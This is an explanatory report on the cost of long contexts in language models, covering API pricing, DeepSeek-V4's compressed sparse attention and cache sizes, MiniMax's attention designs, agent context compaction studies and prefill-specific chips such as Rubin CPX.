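GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, has a lower base price but still carries the surcharge, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). A prompt of 272,000 fresh tokens costs $2.18, while one of 273,000 crosses the surcharge threshold and costs $4.37. People who use Codex through a ChatGPT account do not pay extra for long contexts, according to OpenAI's help pages.

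All three companies have used the same multipliers, 2 for input and 1.5 for output. The cost of attention during prefill plausibly explains why the input price rises more. But the companies run different models on different chips, so their costs are unlikely to rise by exactly the same factors. The shared multipliers look more like a pricing convention than a measurement of cost.

The table shows the terms for four leading models, with prices in dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's figures are from October and do not cover its newer Fable 5.2.

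| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Long-context surcharge | Reading 500,000 fresh tokens | Reading 500,000 cached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | None | $5.00 | $0.125 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | None | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | Above 272,000 tokens | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | None | $2.00 | $0.10 |

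### Price or capacity

The last two columns matter most for agents, which resend most of their context. An agent that makes 100 calls to Fable 5.1 with the same 500,000 tokens would pay $500 for input without caching and about $19 with it. The first cached call would cost $6.25, because storing the context for five minutes adds 25% to the input price, and each of the other 99 would cost $0.125. This assumes that each call comes before the cache expires.

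Most API customers now decide how much long context to use based on price. Capacity limits remain, but they mainly affect heavy users. OpenAI's lowest listed tier allows a million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra, enough for about one request of the maximum length. Developers also charge according to how soon customers want an answer. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, and according to TrustList, OpenAI takes 30 to 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra requests when customers give it two or eight hours to finish them. These discounts make sense if chips are busy at some hours and idle at others.

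Scarce chips may also explain why prices were so far above the estimated cost in mid-2026. A developer with idle chips can often earn more by cutting its price and serving more requests, but one whose chips are fully used has little to gain from extra demand. Anthropic's later price cuts, from $5 to $4 for input between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, fit this explanation because chip rents began to ease that autumn, though competition could have produced the same cuts. High margins can also fund research and training. A developer that keeps half its revenue after serving costs can pay for as much computing for that work as it uses to serve customers. Unless Anthropic pays far more for its chips than the estimate assumes, it could sell long contexts for much less and still cover the cost of serving them.

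## How DeepSeek-V4 cut the cost of a million-token context

The cost estimate for Mythos 5 depended heavily on a guess about the size of its KV cache. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the designs of its models, so anyone can calculate their cache sizes and how much the company saved by changing how attention works.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro on 13 August (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both accept a context of a million tokens. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares them with V3.2, the company's previous main model. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. These are DeepSeek's own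 estimates of operations and cache size, not measurements of speed.

### Smaller entries and an indexer

Developers first reduced the cache by making each token's entry smaller. In Llama 3 405B, groups of attention heads share keys and values, so each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. DeepSeek's earlier models use latent attention, in which each layer stores one list of numbers per token and every head derives its own keys and values from that list. V3.2 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, but its heads do more arithmetic because the list is longer than an ordinary key.

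Smaller entries don't reduce the number of entries the model has to read. V3.2 therefore also uses sparse attention, in which each new token reads only some of the earlier ones. A small component called the indexer chooses which. It keeps a separate short key for every earlier token, computes several short queries for the new token (one per indexer head), and gives each earlier token a score:

score = sum over heads of [head weight × the larger of 0 and (query · key)]

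The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The main attention step then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, whether the context holds 10,000 tokens or a million.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token. With 64 heads and keys of 128 numbers, each score takes about 16,000 operations, and V3.2 repeats the scoring in all 61 layers. At a million tokens, this takes about a trillion operations for each new token, or 13 times as many as applying the model's weights. V3.2 also has to keep the full entry for every token, since the indexer might select any of them later.

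### Merging tokens

V4 reduces both of these costs by merging neighbouring tokens before it stores them. It has two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model.

DeepSeek calls one kind compressed sparse attention. It keeps one merged entry for every four tokens, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Each merged entry is an average over eight tokens, using weights that the model learns, and overlaps with its neighbour by four tokens, as the developers of the open serving software vLLM explain. The layer merges the indexer's keys in the same way. The indexer then scores the 250,000 merged entries, and the main attention step reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash.

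The other kind, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to them all, so these layers need no indexer. They give the model a coarse view of the whole context, while the 4-to-1 layers let it look up particular passages in more detail.

Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens unmerged. Recent tokens tend to matter most for predicting the next one, and a token can't read the merged entry for its own group because that group also contains later tokens. Without these unmerged tokens, a token at position 100 would have nothing to read in a 128-to-1 layer.

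Each merged entry consists of 512 numbers that serve as both key and value for all the attention heads. V4 stores most of these numbers in 8 bits and the rest in 16, so each entry takes 576 bytes. In the 4-to-1 layers, the indexer's key adds another 64 bytes. A 4-to-1 layer therefore stores 160 bytes per token of text, and a 128-to-1 layer stores only 4.5. V4-Pro has 30 of the 4-to-1 layers and 31 of the 128-to-1 layers, so its cache takes about 4.9 KB per token. Llama 3 405B, which has more layers, needs about 260 KB per token.

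DeepSeek also says V4's cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with eight shared key-value heads. This comparison slightly overstates V4's advantage because it assumes that the common design stores its numbers in 16 bits. If that design used 8 bits, V4's cache would be about 4% of the size. vLLM's developers compared V4-Pro with a model like V3.2, using 16-bit storage for both, and found that the cache for a million-token request takes up 9.62 GiB instead of 83.9 GiB, so the design alone makes it 8.7 times smaller.

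### Where the operations go

The published dimensions also let readers check DeepSeek's figure of 27%. The table shows how many billions of operations one new token requires, assuming V3.2's indexer has the same number and size of heads as V4's.

| | V3.2, 100,000 tokens | V4-Pro, 100,000 tokens | V3.2, 1 million tokens | V4-Pro, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 74 | 98 | 74 | 98 |
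| Indexer | 100 | 12 | 999 | 123 |
| Main attention | 35 | 16 | 35 | 74 |
| Total (rounded) | 209 | 127 | 1,108 | 295 |

By this count, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations at a million tokens, which matches DeepSeek's figure. For V4-Flash, the same method gives 12%, compared with DeepSeek's 10%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the indexer, which scores a quarter as many entries in half as many layers. The reduction is smaller for shorter contexts. V4-Pro still needs 61% of V3.2's operations at 100,000 tokens and more than 90% at 10,000.

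Total work still grows faster than the length of the input, but attention doesn't take as much arithmetic as the weights until about 470,000 tokens in V4-Pro, compared with 98,000 in Llama 3 405B. Processing a fresh million-token input takes about 200 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 4,940 × 10¹⁵ for the Llama design. The weight work is 8 times smaller because V4-Pro has fewer active parameters, and the attention work is 40 times smaller. With the same chips, rent and efficiency as in the Mythos 5 estimate, the processing would cost about 6 cents instead of $1.50.

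A much longer context would again require large amounts of memory and computation. Going from one million to two million tokens would double V4-Pro's cache and nearly quadruple the attention work in prefill. At ten million tokens, a single request would need a 49 GB cache, about what V3.2 needs for one million. Attention would then take about 19 times as many operations per token as the calculations that use the model's weights.

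### Requests per rack

In a rack of 72 GB300 chips, V4-Pro's weights, mostly stored in 4 bits, take up roughly 0.9 TB of the 21 TB of HBM. The rest could hold the caches of about 4,000 requests with a million tokens each. By the same calculation, the rack could hold the caches of about 430 such requests for V3.2 and 80 for Llama 3 405B.

Decode is also faster than the cache size suggests, because V4 reads only part of its cache at each step. In the 4-to-1 layers, it reads all the indexer's small keys but only the 1,024 chosen entries. For a million-token request, V4-Pro reads about 0.64 GB of its 4.9 GB cache per step. Real racks would be slower, but at the rated memory speed, one step with 4,000 such requests would take about 6 milliseconds, compared with 36 milliseconds to read the rack's entire memory.

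Prefill then becomes the main limit. The rack would need about 37 minutes at its full rated arithmetic speed to process 4,000 uncached inputs of a million tokens each. Prompt caching is therefore even more valuable with a design like this, and the smaller cache costs less to store, whether in HBM or on disk.

Operation counts also overstate the gain in speed. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method from the Chinese developer MiniMax uses 28.4 times fewer attention operations per token at a million tokens, but makes prefill only 14.2 times faster and decode 7.6 times faster on Nvidia's H800. The speedup is smaller because choosing entries takes time and chips read scattered data less efficiently than data stored together.

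### Accuracy at a million tokens

Merging tokens discards information. The question is how often the model needs what it has lost.

DeepSeek tested V4 with MRCR, a test in which the model must repeat the reply to one of several near-identical requests hidden in a long conversation. In the version with eight requests, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 at every length up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a review by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. DeepSeek says retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines after that.

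The table gives the paper's overall scores for its two long-context tests. CorpusQA consists of questions about large collections of documents and is closer to real use than the other test.

| Model | MRCR, up to 1 million tokens | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| V4-Pro without reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

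V4-Pro's MRCR score of 83.5 is much higher than the 0.59 at a million tokens, presumably because the 83.5 is an average that includes shorter conversations. The last row shows how much V4-Pro depends on writing out its reasoning before it answers. This extra output uses up some of what the design saves on reading the context.

None of these results isolates the effect of compression. V4-Flash beat the larger V3.2 by 44.7 to 40.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, before either model had any fine-tuning. But DeepSeek also changed the optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights during training), the connections between layers, and the training data, which put more emphasis on long documents. The paper's main tables don't include a version of V4 trained with full attention, which would be needed to measure the effect of compression alone.

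The cost estimate for Mythos 5 relies on a theoretical argument that V4's cache is smaller than is best for quality. A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and the cache is the only way for later tokens to use what the model has worked out about earlier ones. It seems reasonable for the cache to hold a few times as many numbers per token as that list. V4-Pro's list has 7,168 numbers, but its cache holds only about 4,000 per token across all its layers, not counting the indexer's keys. On this view, DeepSeek gave up some quality for cheap long contexts, and a developer that prioritised quality would keep a larger cache. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with caches of different sizes.

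DeepSeek has since reduced the cache further. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 bytes of HBM per token for its main cache, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). The methods in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) include reusing cache entries across layers and storing them in 4 bits. A million tokens now take up less than 1 GB, the target Fu set in 2024, though Fu wanted to reach it without losing information.

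DeepSeek announced that it would send all requests for V4-Pro to the new model from 14 September because, it said, the new model had done better in tests of quality, cost and speed. If that is true, the new model was better than V4-Pro despite having an even smaller cache. But PyTorchKR notes that DeepSeek published no data to support the claim, and better training could have outweighed any loss of quality from compressing the cache.

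The price has fallen along with the size of the cache. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's report on the launch, lists V4.1-Flash at $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.003 per million cached ones outside peak hours, and twice as much at peak. Reading 500,000 cached tokens off-peak costs $0.0015, compared with $0.10 for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. V4.1-Flash is probably a much smaller model than either, so the smaller cache explains only part of the difference.

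### MiniMax's return to full attention

The strongest evidence that more efficient attention can make a model worse comes from MiniMax. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model used linear attention in some layers and full attention in the others. A linear attention layer stores a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for each token. It updates the summary with every token, so its memory use and the work per token stay the same at any length. But the summary can't hold everything, and the layer can't go back to the original tokens.

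MiniMax (2025) explains why the company later abandoned this design for its M2 model. The mixed model had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer to one question determines what to look up next. MiniMax designed new tests for this weakness and improved the model until it seemed to match full attention. But the company still could not tell whether those tests would predict performance at an even larger scale, or whether the model had other weaknesses. Software for linear attention was also less mature, particularly for prompt caching and speculative decoding.

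MiniMax also tried sliding windows, which limit some layers to the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the result with full attention. The first four rows of the table show results before fine-tuning, and the last three show results after it.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
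| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with the help of a grammar book (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The losses were largest on long inputs, so a developer who had tested only short ones would have missed them. This is a reason to be careful with claims that a form of attention uses less compute without reducing quality. That includes the claims for V4, whose accuracy declines at the lengths where such losses would appear.

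Other developers kept their mixed designs. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, also finds that a 128-token sliding window harms performance, but that adding an attention sink removes the harm. An attention sink is a learned term that lets an attention head give little weight to all the tokens available to it. With the sink, the mixed model matched or beat full attention on general benchmarks and did better on several reasoning tests. V4 also uses attention sinks. MiniMax had tried them without success and denied that they were the explanation.

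The disagreement more likely arose because MiniMax converted a model that had been trained with full attention. By its own analysis, the attention heads that retrieve information from far back form early in training, and later training hardly changes them. Within days of MiniMax's account, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.6, also released Kimi Linear, a model that mixes linear and full attention. tscholak (2025), a researcher whose team builds mixed models, objects in a reply titled *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax never called efficient attention a dead end.

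MiniMax soon changed course again with its M3 model, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). The indexer chooses 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the main attention step reads the original entries for those 2,048 tokens. Lai and colleagues trained the indexer to match the main attention step's scores, because an all-or-nothing choice of blocks gives ordinary training no signal for improving the indexer.

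Lai and colleagues then compared sparse and full attention in the same 109-billion-parameter model, with a training budget of 3 trillion tokens. V4 lacks this kind of controlled test. On retrieval at 32,000 tokens, a version trained with sparse attention from the start scored 77.5, against 75.0 for full attention and 75.7 for a version converted from full to sparse attention. After further training on long inputs, the converted version came within 0.6 points of full attention on two suites of tests at 128,000 tokens. It lost 2.1 points on finding and ranking relevant documents, and they describe a remaining gap in long-context retrieval. They tested speed at a million tokens but reported accuracy only up to 128,000.

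M3's method also saves less than V4's. It keeps the full entry of every token, so the model can always return to the original, but the cache doesn't shrink. V4 also saves memory by merging the entries of older tokens, but the model can then no longer read those entries individually. The good results for MiniMax's sparse attention therefore support V4's use of an indexer more than its merging of tokens.

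There is also a theoretical reason to watch multi-hop reasoning. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a limit for blocks that combine a fixed-size summary with a single attention layer reading only the highest-scoring entries. To follow a chain of lookups, such a block needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the input length. The paper's remedy is to let the block search the same cache several times. The limit doesn't apply directly to V4-Pro, because it has 30 layers that can each make a new selection, but the result is consistent with the weakness MiniMax found in practice.

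### Closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose how attention works in their leading models, so the best clues come from the open models that OpenAI and Google publish. OpenAI's gpt-oss alternates sliding-window layers with full attention (*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, 2026). Google's Gemma 4 31B has a cache six to nine times as large as V4-Pro's, relative to the square root of its active parameters, but less than half as large as Llama's. Both companies therefore know how to make long contexts cheaper, but have chosen smaller savings than DeepSeek, at least in these smaller models.

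Their prices are not much more informative. Cheaper attention could explain why Anthropic and Google both dropped their surcharges for long requests in 2026, but their estimated margins were also high enough to absorb the extra cost without a change in design.

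## Whether AI agents need long contexts

Coding agents are a good test of whether AI progress depends on long contexts, because their sessions are long and researchers have tried many ways of shortening them.

### How a session grows

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that runs commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The program runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which generates the next command. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds the same loop in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and most other popular agents.

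*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho et al., 2026) measured what filled the context of an open model working on command-line tasks. Command outputs made up 56% of the tokens, and the commands themselves, including any code the model wrote into files, another 28%.

If each turn adds 4,000 tokens to an agent's context, the model receives 4,000 tokens on the first turn, 8,000 on the second and 200,000 on the fiftieth, for a total of 5.1 million over the fifty turns. With prompt caching, it processes each token only once, or 200,000 in all, and reuses the cache for the other 4.9 million.

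| Turns | Final context (tokens) | Input processed without caching | Input processed with caching | Input reused from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,000 | 220,000 | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 5.1 million | 200,000 | 4.9 million |
| 250 | 1 million | 125.5 million | 1 million | 124.5 million |

At the list prices of Claude Opus 5.5, the input for 50 turns would cost about $20 without caching and $1.80 with it, excluding charges for storing the cache. But the total reused input grows with the square of the number of turns, so a 250-turn session would cost about $29 even with caching, while five separate 50-turn sessions would cost about $9.

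Coding agents' requests are now much longer than the 25,000-token average that Epoch AI cites. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The median call to the model had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 tokens of output. The median input in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, which it built from its own Claude Code sessions, is 142,000 tokens (vLLM, 2026).

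Both groups are probably heavier users than most, but context lengths are similar on GitHub Copilot, which has a much broader user base. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, sampled 13 million Copilot sessions from June 2026, which contained 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, an average of about 125,000 tokens per call.

The longest case in Epoch AI's capacity estimate, 128,000 tokens, is therefore close to a typical coding request. But that case assumes 128 fresh input tokens for every output token. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 95.7% of the input came from the cache, leaving only about 12.5 fresh tokens per output token. By a rough calculation, the same chips could write about 2 billion tokens per second at that ratio instead of 500 million, even though each fresh token takes more attention work at the end of a long context.

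Long sessions still cost money when their input is cached. Zhu and colleagues estimate that cached input accounted for 59.5% of the cost at list prices. The median session cost $0.61, but a few very long ones raised the average to $9.70.

### Shortening the history

Agents usually limit their context through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it reaches a set length. The model may write a summary, or the program running it may delete old command outputs by a fixed rule. Compaction is already common. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites Copilot data in which sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

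*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of agent tasks. The models summarised their history whenever it reached a limit of 6,000 to 36,000 tokens, depending on the test. Success rates were between 3.7 percentage points lower and 5.6 points higher than when the models kept their full history. For each model, success rates fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

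Smaller and open models give more mixed results. The table compares full and shortened histories on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The costs reported by Satish and colleagues cover input only.

| Test and model | Method and limit | Success with full history | Success with shortened history | Change in cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Kimi K2.6 | Cutting by rule, 16,000 tokens | 73.9% | 71.9% | −11% | Nguyen and colleagues |
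| Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.6 | Cutting by rule, 16,000 | 59.2% | 61.4% | −53% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.6 | Summarising, 16,000 | 59.2% | 55.5% | −35% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.6 | Summarising, 8,000 | 59.2% | 43.0% | +50% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.5-35B | Deleting old outputs, 15,000 | 53.0% | 53.7% | −29% | Satish and colleagues |
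| SWE-bench, Qwen3.5-35B | Summarising everything, 15,000 | 53.0% | 42.0% | −7% | Satish and colleagues |

Satish and colleagues also found that 11 of 12 methods lowered Qwen's success on Terminal-Bench by 5 to 13 points. The limits in their study were very low, and waiting longer before compacting generally helped. With one kind of partial summary, Qwen's success on a small set of bugs rose from 50.7% to 73.3% when the limit increased from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

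Most of these tasks are also much shorter than real sessions. In Belcak and colleagues' runs with full history, the median task on the same two benchmarks reached 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. The results are therefore stronger evidence that short contexts can replace medium-length ones than that they can replace very long ones.

Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence about very long tasks. They had agents write faster programs for AI chips, in sessions that could exceed a million tokens. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs on one type of chip filled its 256,000-token window before reaching 200 steps, and its programs ran 1.3 times as fast as the standard version. With compaction at 128,000 tokens, its programs ran 2.2 times as fast as the standard version after 200 steps and 3.6 times as fast after 400. These results show that an agent can keep improving its work with a limited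 context, but they don't show that compaction beats a window large enough to hold the whole session, because the uncompacted runs had to stop when they ran out of room.

### Why removing tokens can raise the bill

Prompt caching works only if the start of the input stays exactly the same. If an agent deletes an old output, the provider has to process everything after it again. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a deletion saves money:

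remaining requests × cached price × tokens removed > (1 − cached price) × tokens after the deletion

When an agent deletes tokens from its context, the tokens after them must be processed again at the fresh-input price, which is higher than the cached price. Suppose an agent removes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 more after them. If cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, the deletion saves money only if at least 45 more requests follow. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, cached input costs a twentieth as much, which raises the threshold to 95 requests.

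*The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that either summarising or hiding old outputs reduced costs, in most cases by more than half, without significantly reducing success. Yang and colleagues tested its recommended setting, which hides all but the latest ten outputs. This saved 19 to 25% when cached input had no discount. When cached input was a tenth of the normal price, it raised costs by 116% for one model and 87% for another, because the agent broke the cache on almost every turn.

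Agents may also take more steps to recover information that was removed from their context. *SWE-Master* (2026) warns that deleting file contents and error logs makes a coding agent read the same files again. Compacting the context rarely and removing a lot each time avoids much of the caching problem, which helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues' method saved money.

The provider's costs follow a different pattern from the customer's bill. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models on H100 chips and found that generating each output token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. They estimate that summarising the context would cut the cost of agent tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, but customers would get those savings only if providers charged less for short contexts. Current prices encourage customers to keep long contexts, because cached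 input is cheap and there is often no surcharge for length.

### Notes, searches and separate agents

An agent can also keep notes and discard the rest of its history. In Belcak and colleagues' most extreme test, the model updated a short description of the task's state after each action, then continued with only the task and that description. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of SWE-bench tasks this way, compared with 70.0% with full history, and 51.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 47.2%. GPT 5.6 Sol's score fell by 2.0 points on SWE-bench and 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench. The median peak context was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

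Notes in files can last beyond a single session. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a "playbook" of lessons from earlier work and counts how often each one helped or hurt. The agent also shortens old outputs in stages, which reduces the peak space they take up by about 54%.

An agent can search long documents for relevant passages instead of loading everything. Belcak and colleagues put the documents in files and let the models open parts of them with ordinary commands. On seven benchmarks, Opus 4.5's success changed by between −0.4 and +40.0 points compared with reading the whole input, and GPT 5.6 Sol's rose by between 1.0 and 30.9. The estimated cost fell at least fourfold. As the documents grew longer, the amount of text in the agent's conversation stayed roughly constant.

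The largest gains probably overstate the advantage of searching, because some inputs were far longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. Several of the tests also involve finding facts hidden in unrelated text, a task that suits a search command.

Yang and colleagues tested the opposite approach, giving the agent up to 1,000 lines of code likely to be relevant to a bug at the start. The agent ran 18 to 34% fewer commands to read or search files, but the runs cost 33 to 42% more and did not solve a measurably larger share of the bugs. Agents that were not given this code never looked at 80% of it.

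Dividing work among several agents keeps each context short. If five agents each took ten turns of the 50-turn session above, they would receive 1.1 million input tokens in total instead of 5.1 million. The saving shrinks if they have to read the same files or explain their findings to one another. According to vLLM, 44% of the sessions in SemiAnalysis' benchmark used subagents, typically four.

Dividing work is common, but the evidence that it improves results is much weaker than the evidence for summarising or searching. Combining partial results can also lose information. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a small model to manage its own context instead of reading a long document in one go. Asked for the most common words, the model lost information when it combined its findings, and it became less accurate as the document grew.

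### Accuracy on long inputs

Shortening the context may sometimes help because models use long contexts poorly. In three of the five setups tested in *The Complexity Trap*, the cheapest method also solved more tasks than keeping the full history did.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes finding a stated fact from two harder skills. State tracking means working out the result of many changes, such as what a file contains after a series of edits. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, performance on fact-finding stayed fairly steady, but performance on the harder skills fell by as much as 80%.

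At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 found facts almost perfectly, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a simple guess. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking. A coding agent would therefore do better on problems it could solve by running a program or opening the current version of a file, but many tasks can't be solved in either way.

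How well models handle long inputs depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easier versions, but all did much worse as the questions became harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 already lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence near the middle of the input.

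There is little evidence that models use a full million tokens well. V4-Pro's retrieval score drops sharply between 256,000 tokens and a million. Yen and colleagues prepared million-token tests but didn't run them, because they wanted to leave room for the models' reasoning. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which may do better.

### What short contexts may not replace

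Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction must fail on some tasks. If an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report any one of them, no short summary can hold every result. They suggest saving the full record in a file and searching it when necessary, which works when the agent knows what to look for.

Compaction can also lose the reasons for a decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose an approach, confirmed it and began work, but after compaction treated that approach as impossible, although the information it needed was still available. This is a single case, but success rates on short benchmark tasks would miss many such failures. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of several agents and found that only Gemini CLI checks its own compacted context.

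Searching is less useful when the answer depends on the whole record. A forecaster who wants to learn from thousands of past events can't pick out one decisive passage, because each event adds a little evidence. Searching is also less useful when a model learns from examples in its context instead of being retrained. In principle, a model could learn a company's habits or a person's preferences from months of such examples. Longer contexts should make it better at this because they contain more examples. In Yen and colleagues' tests, some models improved up to moderate lengths, but most didn't benefit from the extra examples. For now, accuracy seems a bigger obstacle to this kind of learning than price.

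Cost is a more immediate problem in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. An attempt at a long task can produce as much context as a long user session. The developer must generate the attempt, then process all of it again to update the weights. Stored keys and values depend on the weights, so caches made before an update no longer match the model. If attempts become ten times longer, the same number of tokens covers only a tenth as many attempts, and attention increases the computation per token. For a 200,000-token attempt, attention would account for about a fifth of the arithmetic in V4-Pro, compared with half in the Llama 3 405B design.

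Compaction can reduce this cost too, if developers train models to work with it. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a coding agent when to compact and what to keep. The agent improved with a 16,000-token window and also with a 256,000-token window that it never filled. In experiments on general language training, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance stopped improving or began to fall once the training window was 15 to 32 times the average length of the test texts.

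If long contexts stayed expensive, agents could probably still do most coding work using summaries, notes and searches, though somewhat less reliably. Training agents on tasks that take days would be affected more, because developers could afford fewer attempts and would depend on compaction to preserve the important information. The expense would also make it harder for models to learn from a large body of experience without retraining, but only once they can use that much context well.

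## Chips and racks built for long-context work

Agents can shorten their contexts, and chip makers can try to make long contexts cheaper to serve. Nvidia announced a chip for prefill in September 2025. Six months later it shelved that chip and announced hardware for decode instead.

### Splitting prefill from decode

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so a chip that does both always leaves one partly idle. This waste has become more expensive as the price of memory has risen. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the most expensive component of the GB300. In its example, prefill on inputs longer than about 32,000 tokens keeps the arithmetic units fully busy but leaves most of the memory's speed unused. For Rubin, the generation after the GB300, the article puts the cost of that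 unused memory at $0.90 per chip per hour.

One machine can balance the two phases by running prefill for some users and decode for others at the same time, as in Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6. But a long prefill delays the next token for everyone else on the machine, and giving decode priority makes new users wait longer for their first token.

Disaggregated serving instead runs the prefill and decode phases on separate machines. A router sends each new request to a prefill machine, which processes the input and produces the KV cache and the first output token. The prefill machine then copies the cache over the network to a decode machine, which adds the request to its batch and generates the rest of the answer.

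Copying the cache takes little time compared with a long prefill. In the Llama 3 405B design, a million-token cache is 260 GB. One link of 1 terabit per second could move it in about two seconds, whereas eight H100s need at least five minutes to compute it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache for the same input would take 0.04 seconds to move over that link.

Splitting is less attractive for the short additions that agents make. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median call added 875 new tokens to about 119,000 cached ones. The new tokens must attend to the cached ones, so the prefill machine needs the cache too. With the Llama design, eight H100s could process the 875 tokens in about 0.1 seconds, but fetching the cache over a single link would take 0.25 seconds. An operator may do better to process such additions on the machine that already holds the cache.

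Running prefill and decode on separate machines stops the two phases from delaying each other, but if all the machines use the same kind of chip, the prefill machines still contain HBM that they barely use. Nvidia responded with a prefill chip that has no HBM.

### Rubin CPX

Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for inputs of a million tokens or more. Nvidia's specification lists 128 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory used in graphics cards, and 30 petaFLOP/s (30 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) with 4-bit numbers. The 30 petaFLOP/s figure applies only when many of the weights are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Otherwise, the figure is 20 petaFLOP/s.

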